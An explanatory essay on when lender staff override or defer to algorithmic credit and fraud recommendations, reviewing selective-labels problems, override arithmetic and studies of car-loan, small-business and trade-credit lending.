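# How bank staff overrule or defer to algorithmic credit and fraud recommendations

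## How a model's recommendation reaches bank staff, and how an override is judged

Banks and other lenders use statistical models to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, and card issuers use similar models to estimate how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. According to Collins, Harvey and Nigro in *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review*, statistical credit scoring began in the late 1950s and became common in the 1990s as electronic credit records grew. In many firms, an employee sees the model's output and makes the final decision. An arrangement in which a person must review or approve a machine's output before it takes effect is usually called a *human in the loop*.

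The *recommendation* is whatever the model passes to the employee: a score, a proposed decision, proposed loan terms or an alert. An *override* is a final decision by an employee that differs from the recommendation. *Deference* means following the recommendation, whether or not the employee has examined the case. Whether overrides improve decisions depends partly on which cases reach an employee, and this differs a good deal between lending and card fraud.

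### A loan application

The traditional credit model is a scorecard. To build one, a modeller sorts past borrowers into good and bad accounts and looks for facts in their applications and credit files that separate the two groups. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, describes the procedure in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of an examiners' manual whose text dates from 2007. "Bad" might mean 90 days behind on payments. A normal sample has at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The useful predictors tend to include past repayment, current debt and time with the present employer. Each answer earns points, which are added up to give the score.

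Management then chooses a *cut-off*, the score at which the recommended decision changes. A lower cut-off brings in more revenue but also more defaults, so management has to judge how many more defaults it will accept for the extra revenue.

Lenders differ in what they do next. *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook from another US supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, lists the main practices. Some banks decide by the score alone. Most large retail lenders automatically approve applications with high scores and reject those with low ones, and send only borderline applications to an underwriter, an employee who assesses credit risk. Small banks with few applications tend to have a person decide, using the score as one input among many.

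*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) traces the path of a German consumer loan of up to about one million euros, drawing on a roundtable and interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. The applicant applies online or at a branch. The system combines the bank's own data on income, spending and account history with an outside credit score, usually from the credit bureau Schufa. Fairly simple rules set by management turn the result into a traffic-light rating. Green means front-office staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the system gives no clear recommendation, so the loan officer passes the application to a risk analyst, who reviews it individually and can decide largely independently of the system.

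Staff can also override a green or red light, or bypass the system. One adviser told the researchers about a man who had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension began. The money would easily cover the gap, but in the bank's data he had no income. Another interviewee recalled an employee processing a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave.

Researchers often describe such cases by distinguishing hard from soft information. *Hard information* consists of facts that a lender can record as numbers and check, such as income or past repayments. *Soft information* is what an employee learns from conversation, acquaintance or context and cannot easily record as data. The severance case shows that the distinction depends partly on how forms happen to be designed, because the sum was a number but the rating system had no place for it. Soft information does not always favour the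 applicant. The same study quotes an adviser whose credit department turned down a sound customer because another firm in that sector had once defaulted.

Overrides therefore come in two directions. A *low-side override* approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off. A *high-side override* rejects one who scored above it. (Both terms assume that a higher score means lower risk, which is the usual convention but not a universal one.)

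Collins and his co-authors studied 2,266 applications for home-improvement loans that one large regional US bank received in 1996. They picked a cut-off of 191 on the bank's own score, because a strict rule at that point would have denied 41.7% of applicants, the same share that the bank denied. Among the 444 applicants who scored between 195 and 210, a little above the cut-off, the bank still denied about 23%. Not all of these denials were overrides in the strict sense, since the bank also consulted a credit-bureau score and the researchers had chosen the cut-off themselves. Near the cut-off, though, the bank clearly did not decide by its own score alone. The study had no repayment data, so it could not show whether the denials were wise.

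### A card payment

A card payment allows much less time. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes five layers of control. The first two are fixed rules that run within milliseconds, before the issuer authorizes the payment. The next two, a set of scoring rules and a statistical model, run in near real time and can block the card against further fraud. Only the fifth layer, the investigators, involves people.

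*ARMS* (2020) describes a design in which a model gives each payment a score between 0 and 1, typically the estimated probability of fraud. Rules then combine that score with other facts, such as the amount, to accept the payment, decline it or raise an alert, which starts an inquiry. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes how a retail bank handles these alerts. The bank first sends the alert to the customer, and a fraud specialist takes over if the customer does not respond. If the investigator confirms fraud, they block the card.

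Fraud analysts mostly see payments that the model already suspects, so when they override it, they usually clear a payment. They seldom get the chance to catch fraud in payments the model passed. *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) describes a notable exception: card issuers routinely pull a random set of transactions for manual review, whatever their score. They do this to find kinds of fraud that the model has not yet learned, and they feed the results of these and other investigations back into the system as new rules or training data.

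### Why overrides are hard to judge

Employees can make two opposite errors when using a model. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject or discount a model's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Pay can also encourage either error. For instance, a *volume incentive* rewards staff for the number or value of the loans they make, which gives them a reason to approve applicants regardless of their score.

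Decision records don't show how carefully an officer reviewed an application. The file entry for a green-light application is the same whether the officer studied it for an hour or approved it unread. Labelling a prediction as uncertain does not rule out uncritical deference. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) works through hypothetical loan decisions in which the lender sees a yellow flag on an uncertain prediction, and in one of them the lender still follows the model uncritically.

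The larger difficulty is that a lender learns whether an applicant repays only by making the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, in which the human decisions under study determine which outcomes anyone can observe. D'Amour (2025), a former consultant to a microlending company, explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that repayment records showed whether the loan officers or the model had been right when officers approved loans the model would have refused, but no such records existed when officers refused loans the model would have made.

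A bank can check how its low-side overrides turned out, but not its high-side overrides, because it made no loans to the applicants it denied. The OCC's handbook contains a specimen override report with illustrative figures that appear to assume a cut-off of 650. In the band just below, from 625 to 649, staff approved 60 applicants against the score, and 8% of those loans went bad. In the band just above, from 650 to 674, staff approved 400 applicants and denied 50. Of the approved loans, 5% went bad, but no such rate can be calculated for the denials.

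A bank can make a *bad approval*, lending to someone who defaults, or a *wrong rejection*, refusing someone who would have repaid. It sees only the bad approvals. This is true whether staff override the model or defer to it, so the bank cannot calculate the error rate of its overrides or of its model from its files alone.

Lenders have long known about the gap and have tried to fill it. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, describe two common responses. One is the "known good-bad" approach, which builds and tests the model on approved applicants only. This can be badly misleading because the model will be used on a different population. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants misstated a credit model's accuracy for applicants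 as a whole. The other is *reject inference*, in which lenders guess how rejected applicants would have performed, usually from the records of similar approved applicants.

Reject inference works only if approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded facts are alike. That condition fails when an officer uses soft information. If she turns down one of two applicants with identical files because of something he said at the desk, the other's repayment is little evidence of whether the rejected applicant would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) formally analyzes this situation and derives a range of possible answers. Getting a single answer requires the further assumption that, among applicants with the same recorded facts, chance alone determines whose outcome is missing.

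Lending to everybody for a while to see who repays would be the cleanest remedy, but the FDIC dismisses it as prohibitively expensive. Fraud teams are better off, since reviewing a random sample of payments takes only an analyst's time. But they face delays in learning which payments were fraudulent. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) notes that some frauds come to light only when cardholders report them, sometimes weeks later.

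Comparing staff directly with the model can also mislead, because staff get the harder cases. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applications. The model errs on 5% of the 800 clear ones and 30% of the 200 borderline ones, which makes 40 plus 60 errors, or 10% overall. If the lender sends the borderline cases to underwriters and they get 25% wrong, they cut the errors on those cases from 60 to 50. But an analyst who compared the underwriters' 25% with the model's overall 10% would conclude that they were much worse.

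### Research designs that help

Random assignment is the strongest remedy short of lending to everyone. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) worked out what can be learned from an experiment that randomly decides, case by case, whether the employee sees the recommendation. Suppose there are 1,000 loan applicants in each group. Officers without the model approve 600, of whom 60 default. Officers with the model approve 620, of whom 50 default. The officers with the model therefore made 10 fewer bad approvals and lent to 570 good borrowers rather than 540. The total number of good borrowers is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so the officers with the model must have rejected about 30 fewer of them. Total errors fell by about 40 per 1,000, even though nobody knows how many good borrowers were rejected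 in either group.

The method assumes that the recommendation affects repayment only through the decision to lend. If the model also changes the interest rate or the size of the loan, that assumption may not hold, because loan terms can affect who defaults.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the same problem of unseen outcomes arises. When the judge did not see the recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in about 30% of cases. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

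Such an experiment provides less information about how the model would do with no human at all. When staff reject an applicant whom the model would have approved, the outcome remains unknown, so one can only work out the extremes. Suppose such applicants make up 10% of the records from one group of staff. Staff were right about the whole 10% if all of them would have defaulted, and the model was right if all would have repaid. The difference in error rates is then uncertain by 20 percentage points, which is often more than the difference the lender wants to measure. D'Amour explains how pooling both groups of a trial narrows the range.

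Few banks run experiments like this, so researchers often have to look for approximations in ordinary records. If applications reach officers more or less by rota, a lenient officer will approve some applicants whom a stricter colleague would have refused, and researchers can use the loan records to study how those applicants repaid.

Another approach, *regression discontinuity*, compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. If the cut-off is 650, applicants scoring 649 and 650 are nearly the same risk but get opposite recommendations, so a jump in approvals between them measures the effect of the recommendation itself. In the OCC's specimen report, approvals rise from 15% in the band below the apparent cut-off to 89% in the band above it. Those bands are 25 points wide, so some of the jump reflects real differences in risk, and a proper study would use much narrower bands. The method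 covers only applicants near the cut-off, and it fails if staff can move an applicant over the cut-off by changing the data they enter.

*Difference-in-differences* suits a model that a bank introduces branch by branch. Suppose the default rate falls from 8% to 5% in branches that have just received the model, and from 8% to 7% in branches still waiting for it. The researcher assumes that the first group's rate would also have fallen by one point without the model, and credits the model with the other two points of its fall. That assumption is hard to believe if the bank gave the model first to its most troubled branches, or its best-run ones.

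### The arithmetic of a useful override

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, split the result of a recommendation system into two parts: the outcome if people simply followed every recommendation, and the gain or loss from their departures. For a yes-or-no decision the second part comes down to a short formula. Let the model err in a share *e* of cases. Let staff override a share *s* of its errors and a share *f* of its correct recommendations. Each override of an error fixes it, and each override of a correct recommendation creates a new error, so

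change in accuracy = e·s − (1 − e)·f

If a model errs on 10% of 1,000 applications, it makes 100 errors and 900 correct recommendations. Suppose staff catch 40% of the errors. Whether overrides reduce the total number of errors then depends on how often staff also override correct recommendations.

| | f = 2% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed | 40 | 40 |
| Errors created | 18 | 90 |
| Total overrides | 58 | 130 |
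| Share of overrides that were right | 69% | 31% |
| Accuracy (model alone: 90%) | 92.2% | 85.0% |

The staff in the two columns are equally good at spotting the model's mistakes, but those in the second column leave the bank worse off than if they had never overridden the model. Overrides do more harm than good once *f* exceeds about 4.4%. For overrides to help, staff must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, because right ones are nine times as common. That ratio rises as models improve. Automation bias appears as a low *s*, and algorithm aversion as a high *f*. If the bank sends only borderline cases to its staff, *e* is the error rate among those cases, which will usually be higher, so the required ratio will be lower.

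The formula treats every error alike, and lenders do not. A bad approval can lose much of the principal, whereas a wrong rejection loses only the profit on one loan. Call the loss on a default *L* and the profit on a repaid loan *G*, and suppose that an applicant below the cut-off has a chance *p* of repaying. A low-side override then earns *p·G* on average and loses *(1 − p)·L*. It breaks even when the two are equal:

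p = L / (L + G)

McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same threshold for a hiring decision. If a lender loses $500 on a default and earns $100 on a repaid loan, the break-even chance of repayment is 500/600, or about 83%. An officer who puts an applicant's chance of repayment at 75% should therefore decline the loan. A raw score only ranks borrowers, so a lender must know what probability each score corresponds to before it can use the threshold. The FDIC therefore expects banks to keep *odds charts*, tables that show how many borrowers at each score turn out bad, and to correct them against actual results.

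Because a default costs the bank more than a good loan earns, overrides can raise accuracy but lose money, or lower accuracy but save money. If all 58 overrides in the table's first column were low-side, the 40 borrowers who repaid earned the bank $4,000 and the 18 who defaulted cost it $9,000. Accuracy rose, but the bank lost $5,000. If all 130 overrides in the second column were high-side, staff avoided 40 defaults, which saved $20,000, and gave up 90 good loans, which would have earned $9,000. Accuracy fell by five points, but the bank gained $11,000. A study that reports only how often staff were right can therefore mislead readers about whether the overrides benefited the bank.

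Supervisors have a rough version of the break-even test. If a bank has set its cut-off sensibly, it roughly breaks even on the applicants who barely pass, so the OCC advises banks to compare low-side overrides with the lowest passing score band. It says the best-scoring overrides should in theory do better than those marginal passes, presumably because someone had a reason to pick them out. In its sample report they do worse, with 8% bad compared with 5% of the marginal passes.

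No comparable check exists for high-side overrides. D'Amour notes that a bad approval mostly hurts the lender, while a wrong rejection mostly hurts the applicant. A bank that reviews its overrides by their effect on its loan losses will catch bad approvals but miss wrong rejections.

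## Car loans: automated and human underwriting compared

An override helps only if the employee knows or notices something that the model misses. To find out how often that happens, a lender can have people and a machine decide similar applications separately, then compare how their loans turn out. A large US car lender did this from 2013, and *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) analyzes its records up to July 2019.

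### The experiment

The lender buys loans from more than 4,000 car dealerships in 40 states. When a customer applies for a car loan, the dealer sends the application to several lenders, and interested lenders bid by offering terms. Most of this lender's borrowers have weak credit records. They paid about 19% interest on average, and more than a fifth defaulted.

In 2013 the lender launched an automated system that could make all of an underwriter's decisions. It kept its underwriters and randomly assigned each application to the system or to an underwriter, with equal probability. It assigned about 2 million applications this way, which led to roughly 140,000 loans.

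Underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers by facts such as credit score and income, and everyone in a tier got the same interest rate. The machine put the risk factors into an equation whose weights came from a regression on past defaults. A slightly riskier borrower would therefore get a slightly higher rate from the machine, but the same rate from an underwriter unless the difference pushed the borrower into the next tier.

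The researchers measured profit as the present value of everything the lender received on a loan minus what it paid for the loan, divided by what it paid. Loans priced by human underwriters earned 26.4%, and the machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more (10.2% in relative terms). The machine's loans also had interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher and a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower (6.8% in relative terms). Higher rates make a loan harder to repay, so the machine seems to have matched prices to risks better rather than just charging everybody more.

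Only about 19,000 of the loans had reached the end of their original term, so the profit figure depends heavily on the researchers' forecasts of later payments. But the machine's advantage among those 19,000 was 2.5 points, nearly the same as in the full sample.

A more serious gap is that the data cover only the loans the lender made. Indarte (2021), in a conference discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, pointed out that this makes the randomization hard to check, because nobody can compare the two pools of applicants. The machine made about half of the loans, which is somewhat reassuring, since one would expect that if the random assignment was fair and the two sides won bids about equally often. It also means the machine's higher profit per loan did not come from lending to far fewer people. The experiment still provides no information about wrong rejections on either side.

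### Where the gap arises

The machine's advantage was largest with the riskiest borrowers. Jansen and colleagues' appendix divides borrowers into thirds by credit score and by debt relative to income. The table shows how many percentage points more profit the machine's loans earned in each group.

| | High debt | Medium debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Medium credit score | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
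| High credit score | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

According to the abstract of the published *Rise of the Machines*, people and the machine performed similarly on low-risk, less complex loans, so the profitability gap should nearly disappear there. When loans are grouped by credit score and debt alone, the gap is smaller for borrowers with high scores and low debt, but their loans were still 2.6 points more profitable when the machine underwrote them.

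The researchers trained a model on the lender's loans from before the experiment, and called a loan complex if the model's default predictions for similar loans tended to be far off. The profit gap widened with complexity even when they controlled for the probability of default, but the probability of default made no significant difference to the gap when they controlled for complexity. The underwriters seem to have struggled more with borrowers who were hard to predict than with borrowers who were likely to default. This fits poorly with the common view that people are most useful on unusual cases.

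The gap was also large at one loan-to-value threshold. If a loan to a high-risk borrower exceeded 125% of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge a higher rate, which made the bid less likely to win. Underwriters had a personal reason to win bids, since Indarte reports that they earned about $41 per contract on average. They also received quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed.

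The underwriters' loans bunched just below the 125% limit. Compared with the machine's loans at the same point, these loans went to borrowers with lower credit scores, more debt and more past bankruptcies than nearby loans would suggest, and the interest rates were lower. The machine's profit advantage there was 7.5 points, against 2.3 points for loans slightly further from the limit. The difference in defaults within 36 months was 8 points wider than for those neighbouring loans. The researchers checked whether underwriters had inflated the recorded value of cars to get loans under the limit, and found no sign of it.

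Jansen and colleagues conclude that the machine had two advantages over human underwriters, in that it handled complex loans better and was not paid commission. Indarte asked whether these advantages might be the same, since complex loans may be easier to manipulate. She suggested testing whether underwriters' decisions earned them more pay than the machine's decisions would have. If they did, the underwriters' poor results on complex loans would be little evidence of their ability. The experiment does not settle this, and evidence on volume incentives has to come from studies that varied pay directly.

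### The standard for overrides

This experiment compares people with a machine but does not measure overrides, because the underwriters had no recommendation to accept or reject. An underwriter who sees the machine's proposed terms might do much better than one who starts from a guideline sheet.

The comparison still matters for overrides because it shows what the lender could have earned without them. Suppose the lender had let underwriters see and change the machine's terms, and their loans had earned 28%. The machine alone earned about 29.1%, so the changes would have cost the lender about 1.1 points, before counting the underwriters' pay. A manager who compared the 28% only with the 26.4% that underwriters earned alone might still conclude that people and machine work well together.

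The results also give lenders reason to question the common practice of deciding clear cases automatically and referring the rest to staff. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) reports that staff at US car lenders also get applications with inconsistent data. Staff are well suited to some of this work, such as phoning a dealer about a social security number that doesn't match an address. But many of the referred applications probably resemble those on which Jansen and colleagues' underwriters did worst. A lender can't assume that its staff will beat the model on a case just because the case is difficult for the model.

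### What loan officers do with a file

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) looks more closely at how people make mistakes in lending. It covers more than 30,000 loans that a large Chinese lender made to small businesses between 2011 and 2015, typically for about $8,000 and without collateral. The lender had no scoring model and assigned applicants at random to loan officers, who worked from a file of 70 facts about the borrower and the business. The officers could also look at photographs of the premises and phone the borrower, the borrower's family or coworkers. Since every borrower paid about the same interest rate, the officers' main decision after approving a loan was how much to lend.

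Liu trained a machine-learning model to predict repayment from the file, then worked out what would have happened if the lender had used it. The lending rule was deliberately modest, only reassigning the loan sizes that officers had chosen within each month. It gave the largest loans to the borrowers the model rated safest, but never more than they had asked for. If officers had lent 30,000, 50,000 and 90,000 yuan to three borrowers, the rule would reassign the same three sums among them. Liu estimates that this would have raised profit by at least 38%.

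That figure is an estimate, because the lender never tried the rule. Nobody knows how a borrower who received 30,000 yuan would have managed a loan of 90,000, so Liu had to estimate how loan size affects repayment. Still, the model used only information that the officers also had, so the result is hard to attribute to better data.

To separate the officers' use of hard information from their use of soft information, Liu built a second kind of model, one for each of 28 officers, that predicted the officer's decisions from the file. The prediction represents how that officer uses hard information, and Liu attributes any difference between it and the actual decision to soft information. For instance, if an officer's model predicts a loan of 50,000 yuan and she lends 60,000, the extra 10,000 presumably reflects something she heard on the phone or saw in a photograph.

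Liu finds that the remainder strongly predicts how loans turn out, which pure noise would not do, so at least some of it is information. It could also contain haste, mood or habits that the model failed to capture, and the method can't measure how much of it is information.

The hard-information part shows three weaknesses:

- **Officers used few of the facts.** The file yields 205 variables once each category, such as each industry, counts separately. Of these, 147 had strong predictive power for repayment in Liu's model, but individual officers used only 25 to 56.
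- **They combined facts in simple ways.** Adding up those 25 to 56 variables with fixed weights reproduces almost 90% of the variation in how officers used the file. Doing the same with the 147 variables reproduces only 66% of the variation in the repayment model's predictions. The rest depends on curves and combinations. Education might matter a lot in one industry and hardly at all in another, for example, and a fixed weight for education misses this.
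- **They overreacted to striking bad news.** Liu called an accounting figure salient if it fell in the worst 5% of all borrowers. Such figures are a real warning: 28.1% of defaulters had at least one, compared with 15.8% of those who repaid. But officers cut these borrowers' loans by more than the risk justified.

The last of these had a useful side effect. Striking figures distorted how officers read a file, but officers also gathered more soft information after seeing one, probably because a sudden drop in cash flow is an obvious thing to ask about.

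Liu's account would explain why Jansen and colleagues' underwriters did worse than the automated system mostly on complex loans. Someone who adds up a few familiar facts about a borrower will do fine when those facts all point the same way, and badly when the answer depends on how they interact. This inference spans two countries and two very different kinds of loan. Pay may also have contributed to the errors in China, where bonuses depended on revenue from approved loans, though Liu thinks a simple wish to lend more is unlikely to explain them, because officers also lent too little to good borrowers.

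The officers in Liu's study were poor at weighing the information in the file but found out things that weren't in it. This suggests a division of labour in which the model weighs the file and staff gather information it lacks. Studies of staff who see a model's recommendation would need to test whether they can add such knowledge without undoing the model's better weighing of the file.

### Automated underwriting in the pandemic

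Jansen and colleagues' data end before COVID-19, so their machine was never tested during a sudden change in the economy. Khoei argues that people have the advantage in such periods. Models learn from past loans, which became a poor guide in spring 2020. Many people lost their jobs, while government support and permission to delay payments kept credit scores artificially high. Underwriters could adjust their decisions based on the news before there was new repayment data to update a model.

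US lenders that bundle car loans into public securities must report on each loan, including whether a person or an automated system approved it. Khoei found that the chance of automated approval jumped at a credit score of 720 at Nissan's finance company and at scores of 660 and 700 at Volkswagen's. Khoei combined a regression discontinuity at these scores with difference-in-differences to test whether the gap in defaults between borrowers just above and just below them changed once the pandemic began. The sample has 179,968 new-car loans from 2018 to 2022.

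Crossing a threshold changed only the *chance* of automation, by about 8.5 percentage points before the pandemic and 5.6 points after it began in the main regressions. The method therefore divides the change in an outcome at the threshold by the change in automation. If automation rises by 8 points and defaults rise by 0.4 points, the implied effect of automation is 0.4 divided by 0.08, or 5 points, for the borrowers whose type of underwriting depended on the threshold.

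Khoei found no significant difference between automated and human decisions before the pandemic, although the estimate is too imprecise to show that they were equally good. Afterwards, the default rate on automated loans rose relative to that on human-underwritten loans by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 within 24 months and 14.3 within 36 months. The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 26 percentage points.

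A second comparison covers about 4.5 million loans. The share of loans that defaulted within 36 months rose by 2.6 percentage points at lenders that fully automated underwriting, relative to lenders that also used human underwriters.

I would treat the 14-point figure with suspicion.

Automated systems approved about a third of the loans in the sample, and only 2.7% of all the loans defaulted within 36 months. Even if every default had been on an automated loan, the default rate on those loans would have been only about 8%. The estimate can apply only to the small minority of borrowers whose applications would have gone to a human underwriter if they had scored slightly lower.

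The estimate may also reflect a general fall in defaults. Before the pandemic, 3.5% of borrowers above the thresholds and 4.8% of those below them defaulted within 36 months, a gap of 1.3 points. Khoei's averages imply that loans made later defaulted far less often. A 60% fall in both rates would shrink the gap to about 0.5 points, even if people and machines judged applications equally well. Khoei's equations hold the effect of credit scores on default constant over time, so this 0.8-point change could appear as an effect of automation. Dividing it by 5.6 points gives about 14 points, the size of the estimate. Letting the effect of credit scores change in 2020 would test this explanation.

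The comparison between lenders has a similar weakness. Before the pandemic, 8.3% of loans defaulted at the lenders that also used people, against 2.2% at the fully automated ones. If both rates had fallen by the same proportion, the first group's rate would have fallen by more percentage points, and the automated lenders would have seemed to get worse by comparison. Khoei compares borrowers with similar scores and incomes in the same period, which probably removes only part of this problem.

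Even if the effect is real, it could have a simpler cause than good judgment about individual borrowers. After the pandemic began, automated loans were larger relative to the car's value than the loans people approved. Khoei infers that underwriters had become stricter, but the comparison shows only that the two groups diverged. An earlier version of *When Models Fail* (July 2025) used 13,924 loans and found a 6.3-point rise in relative defaults with loan terms largely unchanged. The two versions therefore support different accounts of what underwriters did.

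If underwriters became stricter with everyone, management could have put the same limits into the automated system without waiting for new repayment data. It would be better evidence of human judgment if underwriters had picked out the borrowers whose jobs were actually in danger, but the data don't include their reasons for each decision.

Higher interest rates probably explain little of the 14.3-point difference in defaults. Rates on automated loans rose by about 3.3 points relative to the other loans, and Khoei's dissertation, *Essays in Consumer Credit Markets* (2026), estimates that each extra point of interest raises car-loan defaults by 0.41 points. The higher rates would therefore account for about 1.4 points of the difference.

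The gap narrowed over the following years, which Khoei attributes to lenders updating their models. If so, the pandemic exposed an out-of-date model, and human underwriters had an advantage only until the lender fixed it. A lender would have had trouble confirming this in time, because most of the estimated difference in defaults appeared more than a year after the loans were made.

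## Trade credit and company loans: letting lenders adjust the score

The car-loan underwriters never saw the machine's proposals, so their decisions could not show how lenders override them. Testing that requires lenders who all receive the same recommendation and differ only in how easily they can depart from it. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports such a test with 428 firms that sell to other businesses on credit.

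### The slider

A supplier gives *trade credit* when it lets a business customer pay later. A wholesaler that ships $50,000 of clothing to a shop and allows 45 days for payment has in effect lent the shop $50,000. The loans in this study carried no interest, so the supplier mainly had to decide how much each customer could owe. Suppliers often know a lot about their customers because they take the orders and sometimes visit the premises.

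All 428 firms subscribed to Credit2B, a platform that pools payment records. Every month, each subscriber uploads what its customers owe and how late their payments are. A neural network, a model that learns patterns from past examples, combines these records with credit-bureau reports, company accounts and other data to estimate the chance that a customer will pay on time. The platform converts this estimate into a score from 0 to 100. It then recommends a credit line, the most that the supplier should let the customer owe. It calculates the line the customer would get with a perfect score and reduces it if the actual score is lower.

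Before the experiment, credit staff at many of these firms could not easily depart from the recommended credit line. Most had to file the platform's report to get a loan approved. Some employers insisted on the recommended figure, while others allowed small departures or required a senior manager's consent. The slider removed much of this obstacle by letting staff change the figure in the report itself. They did this by moving a marker on a scale from "conservative" to "aggressive", with the recommended line in the middle. This made it easier for staff to act on what they already knew about the customer, without giving them any new information.

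Costello and colleagues randomly chose about half of the firms and gave them the slider on November 30, 2018. These firms also got an email, a webinar and a banner on their home page, all encouraging them to use private information about their customers. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the slider and the encouragement. Neither group knew about the experiment.

The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing how lending changed between October 2018 and February 2019 at firms with the slider and at firms without it. Their strictest version compares suppliers of the same customer in the same month. If three suppliers sell to one shop and only one has the slider, a bad month at the shop affects all three, so it can't explain why one supplier's lending changed more than the others'.

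### What the lenders changed

The platform did not save the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred them from what customers owed. If the platform recommended a $10,000 line, a customer owing $15,000 or $5,000 counted as a 50% deviation. This method works only if customers borrow up to their limit, which the researchers think they do because the credit is free.

Deviations averaged about 51% in both groups before the slider arrived, so the firms without it were hardly obeying the model to the letter. The experiment compares more discretion with less. With the slider, deviations rose by 18 percentage points more than without it, or 13 points in the strictest comparison. (Costello and colleagues write "18%", but relative to the starting level the increase was about a third.)

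The increases in credit were much larger than the cuts. This may be partly because a supplier can't cut a credit line by more than 100% but can raise it by any amount. The researchers found no change in the total credit that firms extended, and conclude that staff made many small cuts to offset a few large increases. But their estimate is too imprecise to establish this, since it is compatible with anything from a 30% fall in total credit to a 32% rise.

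Some firms recorded comments about their customers, which give an idea of what staff knew. One firm had heard a rumour that a customer had lost its own largest customer. Another had an email from a customer so short of cash that it sometimes asked an employee to delay cashing a paycheck. The customer promised to pay the supplier eventually because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start. Staff had commented on 18% of the customers with large deviations and 6% of those with small ones. This fits with staff deviating because they knew something, but they may also have written comments to justify deviations they wanted to make anyway.

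The slider affected lending to new customers more than lending to existing ones, by 23 points against 9. This is surprising if soft information builds up over years of acquaintance. But suppliers told the researchers they investigate new customers closely, and the model has few past transactions with those customers to learn from.

### Whether the customers paid

To judge the changes, the researchers recorded how each firm had divided its credit among customers in December 2018, then followed those customers through February. A firm did well if it had given more of its credit to customers whose payments later improved. A payment counted as late if a bill that was current one month was up to 30 days overdue the next, which is much milder than the defaults in the car-loan study. The researchers also used scores from Experian, a credit bureau whose model does not use Credit2B's lending data.

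The table shows how much more each measure changed at firms with the slider than at firms without it. "n.s." marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Customers | Late payment (percentage points) | Experian score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13 | +2.8 |
| Private firms, no social media | −18 | +3.9 |
| Private firms on social media | −5 (n.s.) | +1.0 (n.s.) |
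| Publicly traded firms | −1 (n.s.) | +0.4 (n.s.) |
| Customers with fewer suppliers | −5 (n.s.) | +0.5 (n.s.) |
| Customers with more suppliers | +25 (weak) | −0.8 (n.s.) |

Discretion helped overall, and most of the benefit came from private firms with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn, which are the firms outsiders can learn least about. For private firms with such accounts, staff with the slider did no better than staff without it. Costello and colleagues suggest that models may now gather some of the information that only people used to have. A simpler explanation may be that firms with a social media presence also leave more records of other kinds, which gave the model more data. Either way, staff should have less to add as the data improve. *The value of Man in AI and Man*, on small-business lending, raises the same possibility about a lender whose model uses 20,000 variables.

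Good prediction may explain only part of the better payment record. A customer short of cash tends to pay its most important suppliers first, a point made in one of the recorded comments. A supplier that raises a customer's limit may therefore be paid sooner, which would make its confidence in the customer look justified. The Experian scores are less affected by this because they reflect more than how the customer treats one supplier.

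The study covered only two months after the change, long enough to see late payments but not most eventual losses. Costello also served on the platform's advisory board and presented the slider at one of its meetings. The platform had a commercial interest in a feature that its subscribers liked. Outsiders can't inspect the platform's model, and Costello had agreed to keep its details confidential. These concerns make an independent replication more valuable, though they don't show that the results are wrong.

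The researchers did not register their subgroups in advance, so they could have picked the splits that happened to work. As a check, they had an algorithm search for the groups in which the slider had the largest effect. It selected private firms with at most one social media account and at least four suppliers, which resembled the groups the researchers had chosen. But the algorithm searched only for where staff deviated more, not for where deviating helped.

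### Late payment and lost sales

Staff with the slider seem to have accepted more late payment where many suppliers competed for a customer. The estimated rise of 25 points is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about −4 to +54. It also fits badly with the overall fall of 13 points. The two competition groups cover nearly all the data, and a fall of 5 points in one and a rise of 25 in the other cannot average out to a fall of 13 unless firms also moved a lot of credit between the groups. The true rise may well be much smaller.

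Sales orders grew far more at firms with the slider. Costello and colleagues report a 68% larger increase, but their estimate is in logarithms and converts to a relative increase of nearly 100%, with a range from 4% to 274%. They had order figures only for each supplier as a whole, so they could not check whether the extra orders came from the customers that suppliers were competing over. The figures also rely partly on customers' projections, which may explain why orders could nearly double while the credit that would finance them did not grow.

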